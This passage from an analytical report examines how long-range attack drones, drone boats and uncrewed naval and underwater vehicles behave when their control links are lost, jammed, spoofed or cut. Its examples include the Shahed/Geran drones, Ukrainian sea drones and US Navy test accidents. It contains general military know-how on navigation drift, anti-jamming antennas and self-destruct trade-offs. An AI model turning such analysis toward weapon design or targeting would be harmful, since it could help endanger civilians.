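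Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators to check. The Russian drones are a partial exception only because some failed to explode and their data was unencrypted. A manufacturer could easily encrypt the data.

### When the search finds nothing

A searching weapon also needs an instruction for ending its flight if it finds no target. According to published descriptions, the Harpy self-destructs over a designated area if no radar has come on. This keeps the weapon out of enemy hands, but the area has to be empty and the explosive has to work. Letting the drone run out of power and crash is easier to program, but it leaves a live warhead on the ground, and the enemy may be able to read the software, as Ukraine did.

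Returning saves the drone for another mission but uses range. A drone that can fly 100 km and searches an area 40 km away has 60 km left for the search if it doesn't return, and 20 km if it does. Returning also brings a live warhead back to the drone's own side. The Harop can reportedly return and land. Russia has built a reconnaissance version of the V2U that lands by parachute and carries extra batteries in place of the warhead, but public accounts don't cover what the armed version does when it finds no target.

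The weapon could instead strike a fallback point that a person entered before launch, such as a bridge or an ammunition store. A human would have chosen the target, as with an ordinary long-range strike drone. The choice may be hours old by the time the drone arrives, and a drone that has drifted off course during its search may miss.

A designer could also make the software less selective as the battery runs down, so that the weapon rarely returns or crashes unused. In the earlier example, if the software mistook 3% of civilian vehicles for targets instead of 1%, it would flag 30 civilian vehicles and at most 10 military ones. No public evidence shows that the V2U or the Molniya works this way. Outsiders would probably need the code to find out, because a strike on a poor match looks like any other mistake.

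## Long-range attack drones that fly on without a link

The basic Shahed-136 also attacks without a link. Before launch, a person enters the coordinates of a fixed target, such as a power station, and the drone flies there and dives without searching for anything. Iran designed it, and Russia has used it against Ukraine since 2022 under the name Geran-2. It is a propeller-driven aircraft about 3.5 meters long, with a warhead of roughly 50 kg.

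According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the earliest Gerans could not communicate with their operators after launch. Like the Harpy, they needed no separate lost-link procedure because their only default was to continue to the target. Such a drone has no control signal for an enemy to jam, and it can fly far beyond the reach of a ground station. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* puts the range of most operator-controlled loitering munitions at several tens of kilometers without a relay, compared with hundreds or thousands for a drone that flies a stored route.

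Nobody can recall a drone that has no link. At 180 km/h, a 1,000 km flight takes about five and a half hours. If a ceasefire begins in the first hour, or the crew notices that they entered the wrong coordinates, the drone will still attack. The crew also can't see whether the drone has left its route, so they can't warn a country in its path.

### How a small error grows

The first Gerans combined a satellite navigation receiver with an inertial unit, which limited how far they strayed when the satellite signal was poor. The inertial unit's errors accumulate without good satellite positions to correct them.

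| Distance flown without a correction | Sideways miss if the heading is 1° off | Miss along the route if the speed is 2% off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1.7 km | 2 km |
| 300 km | 5.2 km | 6 km |
| 600 km | 10.5 km | 12 km |
| 1,000 km | 17.5 km | 20 km |

Wind can make this worse. If the inertial unit does not detect a steady crosswind of 10 km/h, the drone drifts 33 km sideways during a 600 km flight.

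Where the jamming happens matters as much as how long it lasts. A drone that crosses 100 km of jamming in the middle of its route comes out two or three kilometers off course, picks up satellite signals again and corrects its course. If the jammed area surrounds the target, the error remains at the end of the flight. A drone aimed at a power station then misses it and may hit nearby houses.

Spoofing can move a drone much farther, as in Iran's account of the RQ-170's capture. If false signals place a drone bound for Kyiv 150 km south of its true position, it ends up 150 km north of the city, in the Gomel region of Belarus.

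Russia's main countermeasure to jamming is an antenna made of several elements. The receiver can combine their signals to cancel whatever arrives from a jammer's direction. Four elements can cancel three sources of interference and eight can cancel seven, according to CSIS. The first Gerans had four elements, and some had 16 by March 2025. With each increase, defenders need more transmitters, spread over more directions, to get the same effect.

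### Ukraine's spoofing and the drones it diverts

Ukraine's best-known spoofing system is Pokrova, a network that sends false satellite positions over large areas. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research group, says Pokrova is meant to distort a drone's navigation data without filling the spectrum with noise. During an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones reportedly turned back toward Russia or flew toward Belarus. People on the ground also notice the spoofing when their phones show the wrong location during air raid alerts.

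Ukraine's air force long had a separate category for "lost" drones, which neither reached a target nor were brought down by air defenses. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reported an assessment that this share had grown sharply in October and November 2024. The Institute for the Study of War gave figures for one of the worst nights for Russia, and Kyiv Post published a British summary for December. The longest count comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025).

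| Period | Drones launched | "Lost" or off course | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 23 | 22% |
| Night of 25–26 November 2024 | 188 | 95, plus 5 that flew into Belarus | 53% |
| December 2024 | About 1,700 | Up to about 800 | Up to 47% |
| 1 March to 12 May 2025 | 7,974 | 2,785 | 35% |

The last row works out to about 1,150 lost drones a month. The December figure is an upper limit because the British summary counted every drone that Ukraine did not shoot down as jammed or off course, including any that hit something.

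These numbers overstate the effect of spoofing because a decoy, a cheap drone meant to draw fire, can count as lost when it runs out of fuel over a field, even if nobody interfered with it. Decoys made up about 40 percent of Russian launches in the last quarter of 2025. More recent data are harder to use. For a night in February 2026, *55 of 83 enemy UAVs were destroyed, with hits at 12 locations* (2026) gives a single total for drones "shot down/suppressed", so losses to jamming can't be counted separately.

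Better antennas have probably reduced the effect of electronic warfare on these drones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that the share of launched drones that hit something rose from 3.4 percent in January 2025 to 17.3 percent in December. Anokhin attributes the rise to 16-element antennas, cameras with live links, and a shift to targets closer to the front. In early 2026, a Ukrainian air force official still claimed that electronic warfare could neutralize nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

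A diverted drone can end up in a neighboring country. The monitoring group Belaruski Hajun counted 49 Russian drones entering Belarus in October 2024 (ABC News, 2024) and 151 in November (Belaruski Hajun, *Military situation*). Russia launched about 2,300 drones that November, so roughly one in fifteen crossed into Belarus. Oliynyk (2024), in *151 Russian UAVs flew into Belarus in November*, reported that, by the group's count, 82 of the 151 flew back into Ukrainian or Russian airspace and 66 disappeared.

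At least one Shahed exploded in the Gomel region. In 2024, the group recorded 395 entries but only ten cases of Shaheds crashing or being shot down in Belarus, according to Babaiev in *Number of Russian drones that entered Belarus in 2024 revealed*. Most of the drones that disappeared therefore either left unobserved or fell where nobody reported them. Ukraine's air force said its electronic warfare helped send drones off course, but didn't say how much. Diverting a drone from a city to a Belarusian forest clearly benefits Ukraine, but it shifts some of the risk to people in Belarus, and a drone that flies back may approach Ukraine from an unexpected direction.

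### Stray drones over NATO countries

The first serious border incident of the war involved a much older drone, the Tu-141, a jet-powered Soviet reconnaissance aircraft weighing several tonnes. On 10 March 2022, one crashed near student housing in Zagreb, Croatia, damaging parked cars but hurting nobody. It had flown for about three minutes over Romania, 40 over Hungary and seven over Croatia. At roughly 700 km/h, it covered nearly 600 km across the three NATO countries.

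Ukraine was the only country known to be using the type, but Ukraine and Russia both denied that the drone was theirs. Croatian investigators found traces of explosives and parts of an aerial bomb, which suggests that someone had converted it into a weapon. Officials did not publicly establish why it flew so far west, and there was no evidence that anyone had aimed it at Croatia. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković complained that NATO should have reacted, and the alliance said it had tracked the flight.

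Russia's intent was much more disputed when its drones entered Poland. The Polish government recorded 19 violations of its airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025, several by drones that came from Belarus. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four of the drones, and four airports closed. Many of the wrecks were unarmed Gerbera decoys. The worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, apparently came from a missile fired by a Polish jet.

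Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus blamed jamming. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional. Poland requested formal consultations with its allies, and NATO began Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defenses along its eastern flank.

The number of drones does not establish whether they were meant to enter Poland. Russia launched more than 400 drones at Ukraine that night, and about 5 percent crossed into Poland, compared with nearly 3 percent that entered Belarus on the November night in 2024. But Poland is much farther from most launch sites, and scattered navigation errors less easily explain why a large group reached it in one night. The drones' stored routes would be the best evidence because they would show their intended destinations.

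Romania faces a different problem because Russia attacks Ukrainian ports just across the Danube. A drone that misses by only a kilometer can come down in a NATO country. On 13 September 2025 a Russian drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Romanian F-16 pilots followed it but decided not to fire because of the risk to people below.

Ukrainian drones also became a concern in 2026, when Ukraine attacked Russian targets around the Gulf of Finland. By early December they had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One struck the chimney of the Auvere power plant in March. In May a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot one down.

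Estonia's defense minister, Martin Herem, said the drones may have strayed into Estonia because of mistakes or technical faults in setting the route, Russian electronic interference, or physical damage from Russian air defenses. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, and the recovered parts gave no evidence that it had. Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's account, since it had sent thousands of drones at nearby targets. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 2 percent strayed into Estonia, and most of those stayed only a few minutes.

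On the night of 10–11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and people in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia received brief warnings to take shelter, Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. They noted that Ukrainian drones had also strayed into Finland that year. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported that both attempts took place over Lithuania. One drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia, and Herem said there was no confirmed explanation.

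Even a drone's owner may remain unknown. On 27 November a drone briefly crossed Latvia's eastern border, and Latvia sent an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying where the first drone had come from, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

Defending against such drones around the clock is expensive. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 meters only intermittently, and Herem estimated that keeping the country's anti-drone weapons constantly ready in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people.

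Designers could reduce the danger by making a drone crash as soon as it leaves a set area, but spoofing can defeat this safeguard by giving the software a false position. A limit on flight time does not depend on satellite navigation and could stop a drone that flies on long after it should have arrived, as the Tu-141 may have done. Such a limit would not prevent short crossings like most of those in Estonia.

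### Adding a link

Russia began to make the simple design of the original Geran more complex in November 2023, when one was found with a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over Ukraine's own phone network. If the link was lost before the drone reached its target, Russian planners could infer that air defenses were near the last reported position and route later drones around them.

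By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard unit with two modems and both Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards. Ukrainian sources cited by Luftlage think the drones can also estimate their position from phone masts when satellite navigation fails. Luftlage found no evidence that Russia had achieved sustained live control through phone networks, which are unreliable for a fast, distant aircraft sending video.

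In the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting Gerans with mesh radios, which let an operator look for a target, choose it and correct the approach during flight. Each radio relays the signals of others, so orders and video can travel along a chain of drones and ground stations. If one drone in the chain goes down, the signal can take another path. In December 2025 Gerans with these radios hit a Turkish cargo ship near Odesa and reportedly a moving train near Korosten, about 80 km from Belarus. A drone that can only fly to fixed coordinates is not suited to either target.

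In September 2026, a jet-powered Geran-5 hit a Kyiv business center while a second drone circled almost 3 km above, filming and relaying the signal, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser quoted in *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). A drone at 100 meters has a radio horizon of about 40 km, but at 3 km the horizon is about 225 km away, far enough to reach from Kyiv into Belarus.

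Practical ranges are shorter. A study by the think tank KI Insights, cited in dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*, puts the limit at 150 to 175 km, about double the previous year's. NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* (2026) lists Kyiv, Dnipro and Odesa among the cities within reach. Gerans sent beyond that range still have to rely on stored coordinates for at least part of the flight.

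### What happens when the link is cut

Russia has not published what a Geran with a data link does when the link fails, and there is no clear public answer from recovered wrecks. Losing the phone network should not affect the flight of a drone that uses it only to report its position. The drone continues to its coordinates, as the first Gerans did.

A lost link affects a drone more if an operator is controlling it live. The drone still has satellite and inertial navigation, so the simplest fallback would be to fly to a fixed target entered before launch. It could also circle until the link returns, but this would use fuel and expose it to air defenses. Some Gerans carry a camera with built-in computer vision, which might allow them to finish an attack on an object the operator has already marked, though there is no clear public evidence that they do.

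If the drone falls back on a stored target when it loses its link, jamming the link can protect a moving train but not a power station. The drone would then behave like an ordinary Shahed, which is still dangerous. To stop it, defenders would have to disrupt its navigation as well or shoot it down.

Jamming the mesh is difficult because, as Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* explains, a jammer has to silence all the drones in the network. Shooting down the relay drones may work better when there are few of them, since the signal then has no alternative path.

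### Links that someone else can switch off

Satellite internet avoids the mesh's range limit. A Geran carried a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, as early as September 2024, though CSIS found that such terminals never became standard equipment. Russian forces also used smuggled and stolen terminals on other drones. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine.

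The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the block was already weakening Russia's attacks on distant supply routes but would probably not stop those closer to the front. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) considered the Russian adaptations that followed even harder to counter. Gerans had carried mesh radios since the summer before the block, so the block accelerated Russia's use of them but did not start it, contrary to some accounts.

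It also made the link more expensive. Texty.org.ua, summarizing the KI Insights study, puts the price of a suitable Starlink terminal at just over $400 and that of a Chinese mesh modem at $2,000 to $12,000. Russia depends on China for these modems, and those that Luftlage examined appear to come from a single producer.

Ukraine learned in October 2026 that its own satellite links were vulnerable too. On 14 October its military reported that drones using Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, were losing their connections above 160 km/h, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Several operations failed. The next day the limit fell to 60–80 km/h, slow enough that a winged drone may stall. It rose again a day later. Sources cited by Western media attributed the restrictions to the Trump administration. The restrictions were still in place on 23 October,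 according to Militarnyi's *Starshield Restrictions for Ukraine Still in Place* (2026).

A speed limit cuts the link to a fast drone while leaving a command post connected. It gives none of the warning signs of jamming, such as a signal that worsens as the drone approaches the enemy, and it may cut the link anywhere on the drone's route.

Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia already uses it for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). If Russia can fit Rassvet terminals to Gerans, operators could control the drones beyond the reach of the mesh, over a network that SpaceX cannot switch off.

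## Uncrewed surface vessels

Stopping the engine and waiting uses little fuel, so it is a natural default for a small remote-controlled boat that loses its link. But a stopped boat drifts, and without power it tends to turn side-on to the waves. An anchor works only in fairly shallow water, because crews commonly let out about five times the depth in line. A boat in 100 meters of water would need half a kilometer of line, and much of the Black Sea is 2,000 meters deep.

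A stopped boat can also obstruct other vessels. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel that cannot maneuver as the rules require is "not under command". It shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and other vessels must keep clear. A remote-controlled boat that has stopped for lack of orders arguably fits this description, but other crews cannot know that unless the boat turns on the lights automatically. An attack boat designed to avoid detection has no reason to carry them. Another vessel can also tow a stopped boat away, since there is no crew aboard to resist.

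### Ukraine's attack boats

Ukraine's best-known attack boats are the Magura, which its military intelligence service operates, and the Sea Baby, which its security service (SBU) operates. Both are low, fast boats that an operator steers by camera into a ship or a bridge. Published descriptions of the Magura V5 give a length of 5.5 meters, a cruising speed of 22 knots (41 km/h) and a payload of 320 kg.

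The boats depend on satellites because their targets are too far away for direct radio contact with shore. A boat with an antenna a meter above the water can stay in direct contact with a 100-meter mast on shore only out to about 45 km. Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, was around 150 nautical miles (280 km) from Ukrainian-held coasts in 2022, according to Counter-IED Report's *Ukraine*.

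On 21 September 2022 a boat of this kind washed up on a beach in Omega Bay, just outside Sevastopol's harbor. It was about the size of a kayak and had one motor driving a steerable waterjet. The Maritime Executive's *Mysterious Uncrewed Vessel Washes Up in Russian-Occupied Crimea* reported that analysts thought a flat panel at the stern might be a satellite antenna. A Russian-appointed official said specialists had examined the boat and destroyed it at sea, according to Militarnyi's *Mysterious surface drone found off the coast of Crimea*.

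Ukraine had first tried to attack the fleet at Sevastopol with such boats on the night of 16–17 September. Obozrevatel (2024) reported, summarizing an article in the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, that the boats lost their Starlink connection about 70 km from their destination. The boat on the beach probably came from this attempt, though no public evidence proves it. To drift 70 km in four days, it would have had to average about 0.4 knots, an ordinary speed for a current. But it would be quite a coincidence for a current to carry it to the entrance of the harbor it was meant to attack, so it may have continued under power for a while after losing its link.

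Russian specialists could therefore study the design before Ukraine's attack on Sevastopol on 29 October. Janes' *Ukraine conflict* judged that the boats in that attack may have been similar to the one on the beach. Video appeared to show hits on a frigate and a mine countermeasures vessel.

### The dispute over Starlink near Crimea

Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, made the failed attack famous a year later. Accounts differ on whether SpaceX cut off a service that had been working.

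| Account | Coverage near Crimea before the attack | What Musk or SpaceX did |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacson's book as first published | Working | Musk secretly told engineers to turn it off within 100 km of the coast |
| Musk's reply | Never activated | Refused an emergency request to activate it |
| Isaacson's correction | Not enabled, though the Ukrainians thought it was | Declined to enable it |
| The Washington Post's correction to its excerpt from the book | Already disabled within 100 km of the coast | Refused to activate it |
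| Ukrainska Pravda, citing witnesses | Working | Switched it off during the attack |

TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes the original passage and Musk's statement that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". DW's *Ukraine* (2023) and Snopes (2023) also report that Musk said he had refused a request to extend Starlink service to Sevastopol. His reason, according to Fortune (2023), was that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Obozrevatel and Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024) gave English readers the Ukrainian version.

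The accounts agree that the boats had no working Starlink connection near Sevastopol and that Musk would not provide one. Isaacson's correction adds little independent support for Musk's version, because it followed a message from Musk. The Post's correction, which The Daily Wire quotes, does not quite match that version. It says Musk "had already disabled" coverage, which implies that coverage had once been active.

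The Ukrainian witnesses could see that the signal had stopped but not why, because an operator's screen looks the same whether a boat has crossed an existing service boundary or SpaceX has just switched off its service. The reported distance slightly supports the Ukrainian account, since the boats should have lost service at least 30 km earlier if it had already ended 100 km from the coast. But both distances are approximate, and the real boundary may have been irregular. SpaceX's service records could settle the question, as could a Ukrainian log showing a working connection in the same waters on an earlier trip.

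The difference matters for planning because Ukraine could have found an existing boundary by first sending an unarmed boat with a terminal, but no trial run can reveal that a provider will cut service on the night of an attack. The Starshield restrictions of October 2026 showed that Ukraine was still exposed to this risk four years later.

### Second links, onboard guidance and self-destruction

Ukraine modified the boats after it failed to get the connection restored, according to Obozrevatel. Sales material for the Magura V5 lists two kinds of link, satellite communication and a mesh radio relayed by an aircraft. A second link helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Two terminals on the same satellite network protect against a broken antenna but not against a loss of the provider's service. A relay drone at 1,000 meters could reach a boat about 130 km away, a little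 under half the distance to Sevastopol, but it would have to stay airborne within reach of Russian fighters.

According to the same material, the boat can navigate by satellite, inertial sensors and camera. If it loses its link 70 km from a moored frigate, it needs about an hour and 45 minutes to reach the ship at cruising speed. If satellite navigation is also jammed and the boat's heading is off by one degree, it misses by 1.2 km, about ten times the length of the ship. It therefore needs a camera and software to find the frigate on the final approach. Software can pick out a warship against an open horizon more easily than a truck on a smoky road, but a harbor also contains ferries, tankers and tugs. A ship under way is harder to find, because at 15 knots it would have moved almost 50 km by the time the boat arrived.

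In October 2025 the SBU presented an improved Sea Baby. *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) reports that the boat has a range of more than 1,500 km, can carry up to 2,000 kg, uses AI to help distinguish friend from foe, and has several layers of self-destruction to prevent capture. The SBU has not publicly explained whether the boat can complete an attack after losing its link or what triggers the self-destruction.

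The simplest self-destruct trigger would be a timer that starts when the link fails, but it could destroy a boat whose connection was about to return. A sensor that detects someone opening the hull avoids this problem, but the explosion may kill whoever finds the boat, including a fisherman. Disarming the warhead and then flooding the hull is less dangerous and still makes the boat harder for the enemy to examine, at least in deep water.

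The choice of lost-link behavior affects neutral countries. The Ukrainian news site Rakurs reported that a Ukrainian sea drone ended up off the Romanian coast in June 2026, and that Ukraine's navy blamed electronic warfare for the loss of control. A drifting attack boat can be much more dangerous than a stray aerial drone, because its warhead may be several times larger and it can float for days.

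The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. This is in effect a link timeout with a required default behavior, and an attack boat could follow it by using a timer and a switch to disarm its warhead. The convention was not written with drone boats in mind, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers one with contact detonators.

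### What the US Navy's larger vessels do on their own

The US Navy has planned medium uncrewed vessels, up to about 190 feet (58 meters) long, and large ones of 200 to 300 feet. They are meant for voyages of weeks, too long for continuous remote steering to be practical. Software follows a stored route and avoids other ships while people supervise from shore or from another vessel. If the link fails, the software can keep doing both without supervision. In 2021 the prototype Nomad sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf of Mexico to California, about 98 percent of it in autonomous mode.

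An uncrewed vessel that loses its link can avoid other ships only if its collision-avoidance software runs on board. When two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by half a nautical mile every minute, so if they detect each other at six nautical miles they have 12 minutes to avoid a collision. The Sea Hunter, a 132-foot trimaran developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was used for early tests of software that follows the collision regulations. Under those regulations, when two powered vessels cross, the one that sees the other on its right must give way, normally by passing behind it, and the other should hold its course and speed.

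Stopping can be the wrong default during an encounter with another ship. If the vessel that should hold its course loses its link and stops, a ship already turning to pass behind it will now be heading toward it. It is safer for the vessel to finish the encounter under the normal rules and stop later, in open water.

Collision-avoidance rules require a lookout by sight and hearing, but The Maritime Executive reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot interpret sound signals or voice radio calls. A person on shore can answer radio calls while the link works, but if it is lost, another captain who calls to agree on who will turn gets no reply.

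The Navy has said that humans will decide when its large uncrewed vessels fire weapons. A vessel that lost contact could therefore keep sailing but not launch a missile at a new target, and an enemy could prevent such launches by jamming its links.

### The test failures off California

In July 2025 the Navy was testing small drone boats from two manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off California. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

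In a test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The boat's captain was thrown into the water, and rescuers pulled him out.

StratNews Global reported that a source told Reuters both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The boats' basic controls and the software that gave them orders came from different suppliers and failed to work together. The breakdowns do not appear to have involved a lost radio link to the operators. Public accounts do not specify which part of each accident was due to human error.

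| | Stalled boat and collision | Towing accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link to the operators | Not reported | Not reported |
| Software | A fault stopped one boat, and the other did not avoid it | The boat's systems did not work together properly |
| Human error | Reported without details | Reported without details |
| A default that might have helped | Nearby boats stop or keep clear when one of them stalls | The engine cannot start while the boat is under tow |

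The accidents are still relevant to lost links, because a break between two programs on the same boat creates much the same problem. The engine controls stop receiving sensible orders and need a rule for what to do next. In the collision, stopping did not keep the boat safe, because the other boat did not avoid it. If all the boats in a group stop when they lose their links, the group needs software that reliably detects stopped boats. In the towing accident, the boat needed to stay inactive, and a physical engine cutoff switch would have been more reliable than another software command.

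After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software, but the Navy kept buying boats. In 2026 a Saronic Corsair helped rescue US troops after an Apache helicopter went down (Kantor, 2026, *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas*). *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) reported an order for 30 medium vessels in September, and *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported a first deployment in October.

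None of this is good evidence about lost-link behavior because, as with the Fire Scout's flight hours, a mission tests that behavior only if the link fails. For its medium vessels, the Navy does not appear to have published lost-link rules comparable to the Reaper's emergency mission, so outsiders cannot tell how long a vessel would keep sailing without a link or where it would go.

### Saildrones in Iranian hands

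In 2022 the Navy was using Saildrone Explorers to watch shipping in the Middle East. An Explorer is an unarmed, 23-foot (7-meter) boat that moves by wind and runs its cameras and sensors on solar power. It sails itself between waypoints while a person supervises by satellite, so if it loses the link, it keeps sailing slowly along its route. It cannot outrun a ship or resist capture.

| | Persian Gulf, 29–30 August 2022 | Red Sea, 1–2 September 2022 |
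|---|---|---|
| Taken | One Saildrone, towed by the Revolutionary Guard support ship Shahid Baziar | Two Saildrones, lifted aboard the Iranian Navy frigate Jamaran |
| Held for | About four hours | Overnight |
| US response | The patrol ship Thunderbolt and a helicopter | The destroyers Nitze and Delbert D. Black, with helicopters |
| Recovery | The Iranian crew let go of the towline | The Iranian crew put both back in the water the next morning |

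Iran said the uncrewed boats in the Red Sea were a danger to shipping. The US Navy rejected that claim and later said that cameras were missing from the boats.

Nobody reported that Iran had jammed the links first, and it did not need to. Even with a working link, the operators could have done nothing except call for help. The United States recovered the boats because its warships were close enough to arrive within hours and Iran chose not to fight over them. A Saildrone seized alone in a remote part of the ocean would have been lost.

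The direct cost was small, because the Navy used commercially available equipment and said the boats held no classified information, but the response was expensive, tying up two destroyers overnight for two small sailing drones. Carrying only replaceable, unclassified equipment is the best protection for a vehicle that cannot defend itself. It also limits what the boat can do, since a more capable sensor would be more valuable to whoever seized it.

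The boats' legal position may also have made seizure more tempting. Warships are immune from seizure by other countries in peacetime, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew under military discipline, so an uncrewed boat does not literally fit the definition. Government vessels on noncommercial service are also immune, and the United States treated the Saildrones as its property, but Iran evidently thought it could take them without starting a battle.

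In September 2026 Iran released a video that supposedly showed a Saildrone burning near the Strait of Hormuz after an attack by the Revolutionary Guard. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a US official said all of the Saildrones were "accounted for and fully operational". Iran had, however, captured an American underwater vehicle the day before the video appeared. An owner who is still receiving a boat's position can deny its loss with some confidence, but after a lost link the owner may not know whether the boat has sunk, drifted away or been taken.

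### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remote-controlled ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. The IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Until then, governments can test the voluntary code.

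The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), starts from an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, including its connectivity. It then distinguishes three levels of trouble:

- In a degraded state, something has failed but the ship can still operate within its envelope. A ship that navigates by itself might lose its remote control center and continue.
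- If the ship can't stay within the envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers defined and tested beforehand.
- If the fallback state fails too, contingency plans take over.

Under the code, a lost connection does not automatically stop the ship. The connection must be monitored, and the ship must enter a fallback state "when necessary". In that state, it must try to avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment until normal operation resumes. It must also be able to alert its operators when it enters the state. Depending on the risks, the ship may need more than one independent fallback.

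Like NATO's airworthiness code for drones, the IMO code lets the designer choose whether a ship should stop, wait, anchor or head for port. It requires that any anchoring arrangements can work automatically or by remote control during a fallback, and that the engines and electrical systems can cope with a lost connection. The ship's certificate comes with a record of each fallback state and the conditions that trigger it, so an inspector can check them, but nearby ships would not normally have that record.

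Several requirements address problems that drones have already had. No single failure should reduce the connection below the capacity the ship needs. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and transferring control between locations must not cause a loss of control. After a security breach at a control center, the ship must disconnect from that center and either enter a fallback state or accept commands from another location. It may reconnect only after someone has confirmed that the center is secure. A Reaper, by contrast, responds to its controls again as soon as the uplink returns.

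The code also requires a human master to be responsible for the ship at all times and to have the means to intervene when necessary. On a ship with nobody aboard, a complete loss of communications makes intervention impossible. In practice, the code handles this with the fallback state, but the ship is then carrying out decisions that people made earlier. The problem resembles the American debate about whether human judgment before a weapon's launch is enough.

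The code would not have covered any of the boats in this section, because it applies to cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on noncommercial service. The IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tons, but military vessels of that size are still excluded. The collision regulations do apply to warships, so a US Navy vessel that has lost its link must still give way when the rules require it.

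## Uncrewed underwater vehicles

Unlike a surface boat, which loses its link when something goes wrong, an uncrewed underwater vehicle loses most of its link every time it dives. Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. At 1.6 gigahertz, roughly the frequency of satellite phones and GPS, a signal loses about four-fifths of its power in each centimeter of seawater, so about a ten-millionth remains at a depth of ten centimeters.

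Lower radio frequencies penetrate farther into seawater. Navies send orders to submarines at around 20 kilohertz, and these signals can reach 10 to 20 meters below the surface. The transmitters need enormous antennas and send at most a few hundred bits per second, and the submarine can't reply the same way.

Sound carries for kilometers underwater but travels at only about 1,500 meters per second. A message to a vehicle 10 km away takes 6.7 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes as long to come back. At 3 knots, the vehicle moves about 20 meters during those 13 seconds. Over such distances, acoustic modems typically carry between a hundred and a few thousand bits per second.

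| Message | Size | Sending time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A short order, such as "surface now" | 20 bytes | 0.2 seconds |
| Position and status | 100 bytes | 0.8 seconds |
| A compressed sonar image | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes |
| One minute of modest video | 7.5 megabytes | Almost 17 hours |

An operator can recall a vehicle by acoustic modem but can't steer it by live video. An enemy can also hear the modem, so a military vehicle may have to keep it silent. A cable avoids this problem, but it limits the vehicle's range and can break. Japan's Kaiko was lost in 2003 when its cable snapped. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, a 2025 review, lists Kaiko among the autonomous vehicles lost at sea, although it was tethered.

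### One real abort logic

Operators give the vehicle a mission plan with limits on depth, time and area instead of steering it, and have it surface and call at set times or places. Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum manual* describes this for the Slocum, a small glider used by oceanographers and navies. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that motion into forward travel at about 1 km/h without a propeller.

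The operator writes the mission as a list of behaviors, such as heading for a waypoint or diving between two depths. If two behaviors conflict, the vehicle follows the one higher on the list. The conditions for aborting come first, followed by the instructions for surfacing.

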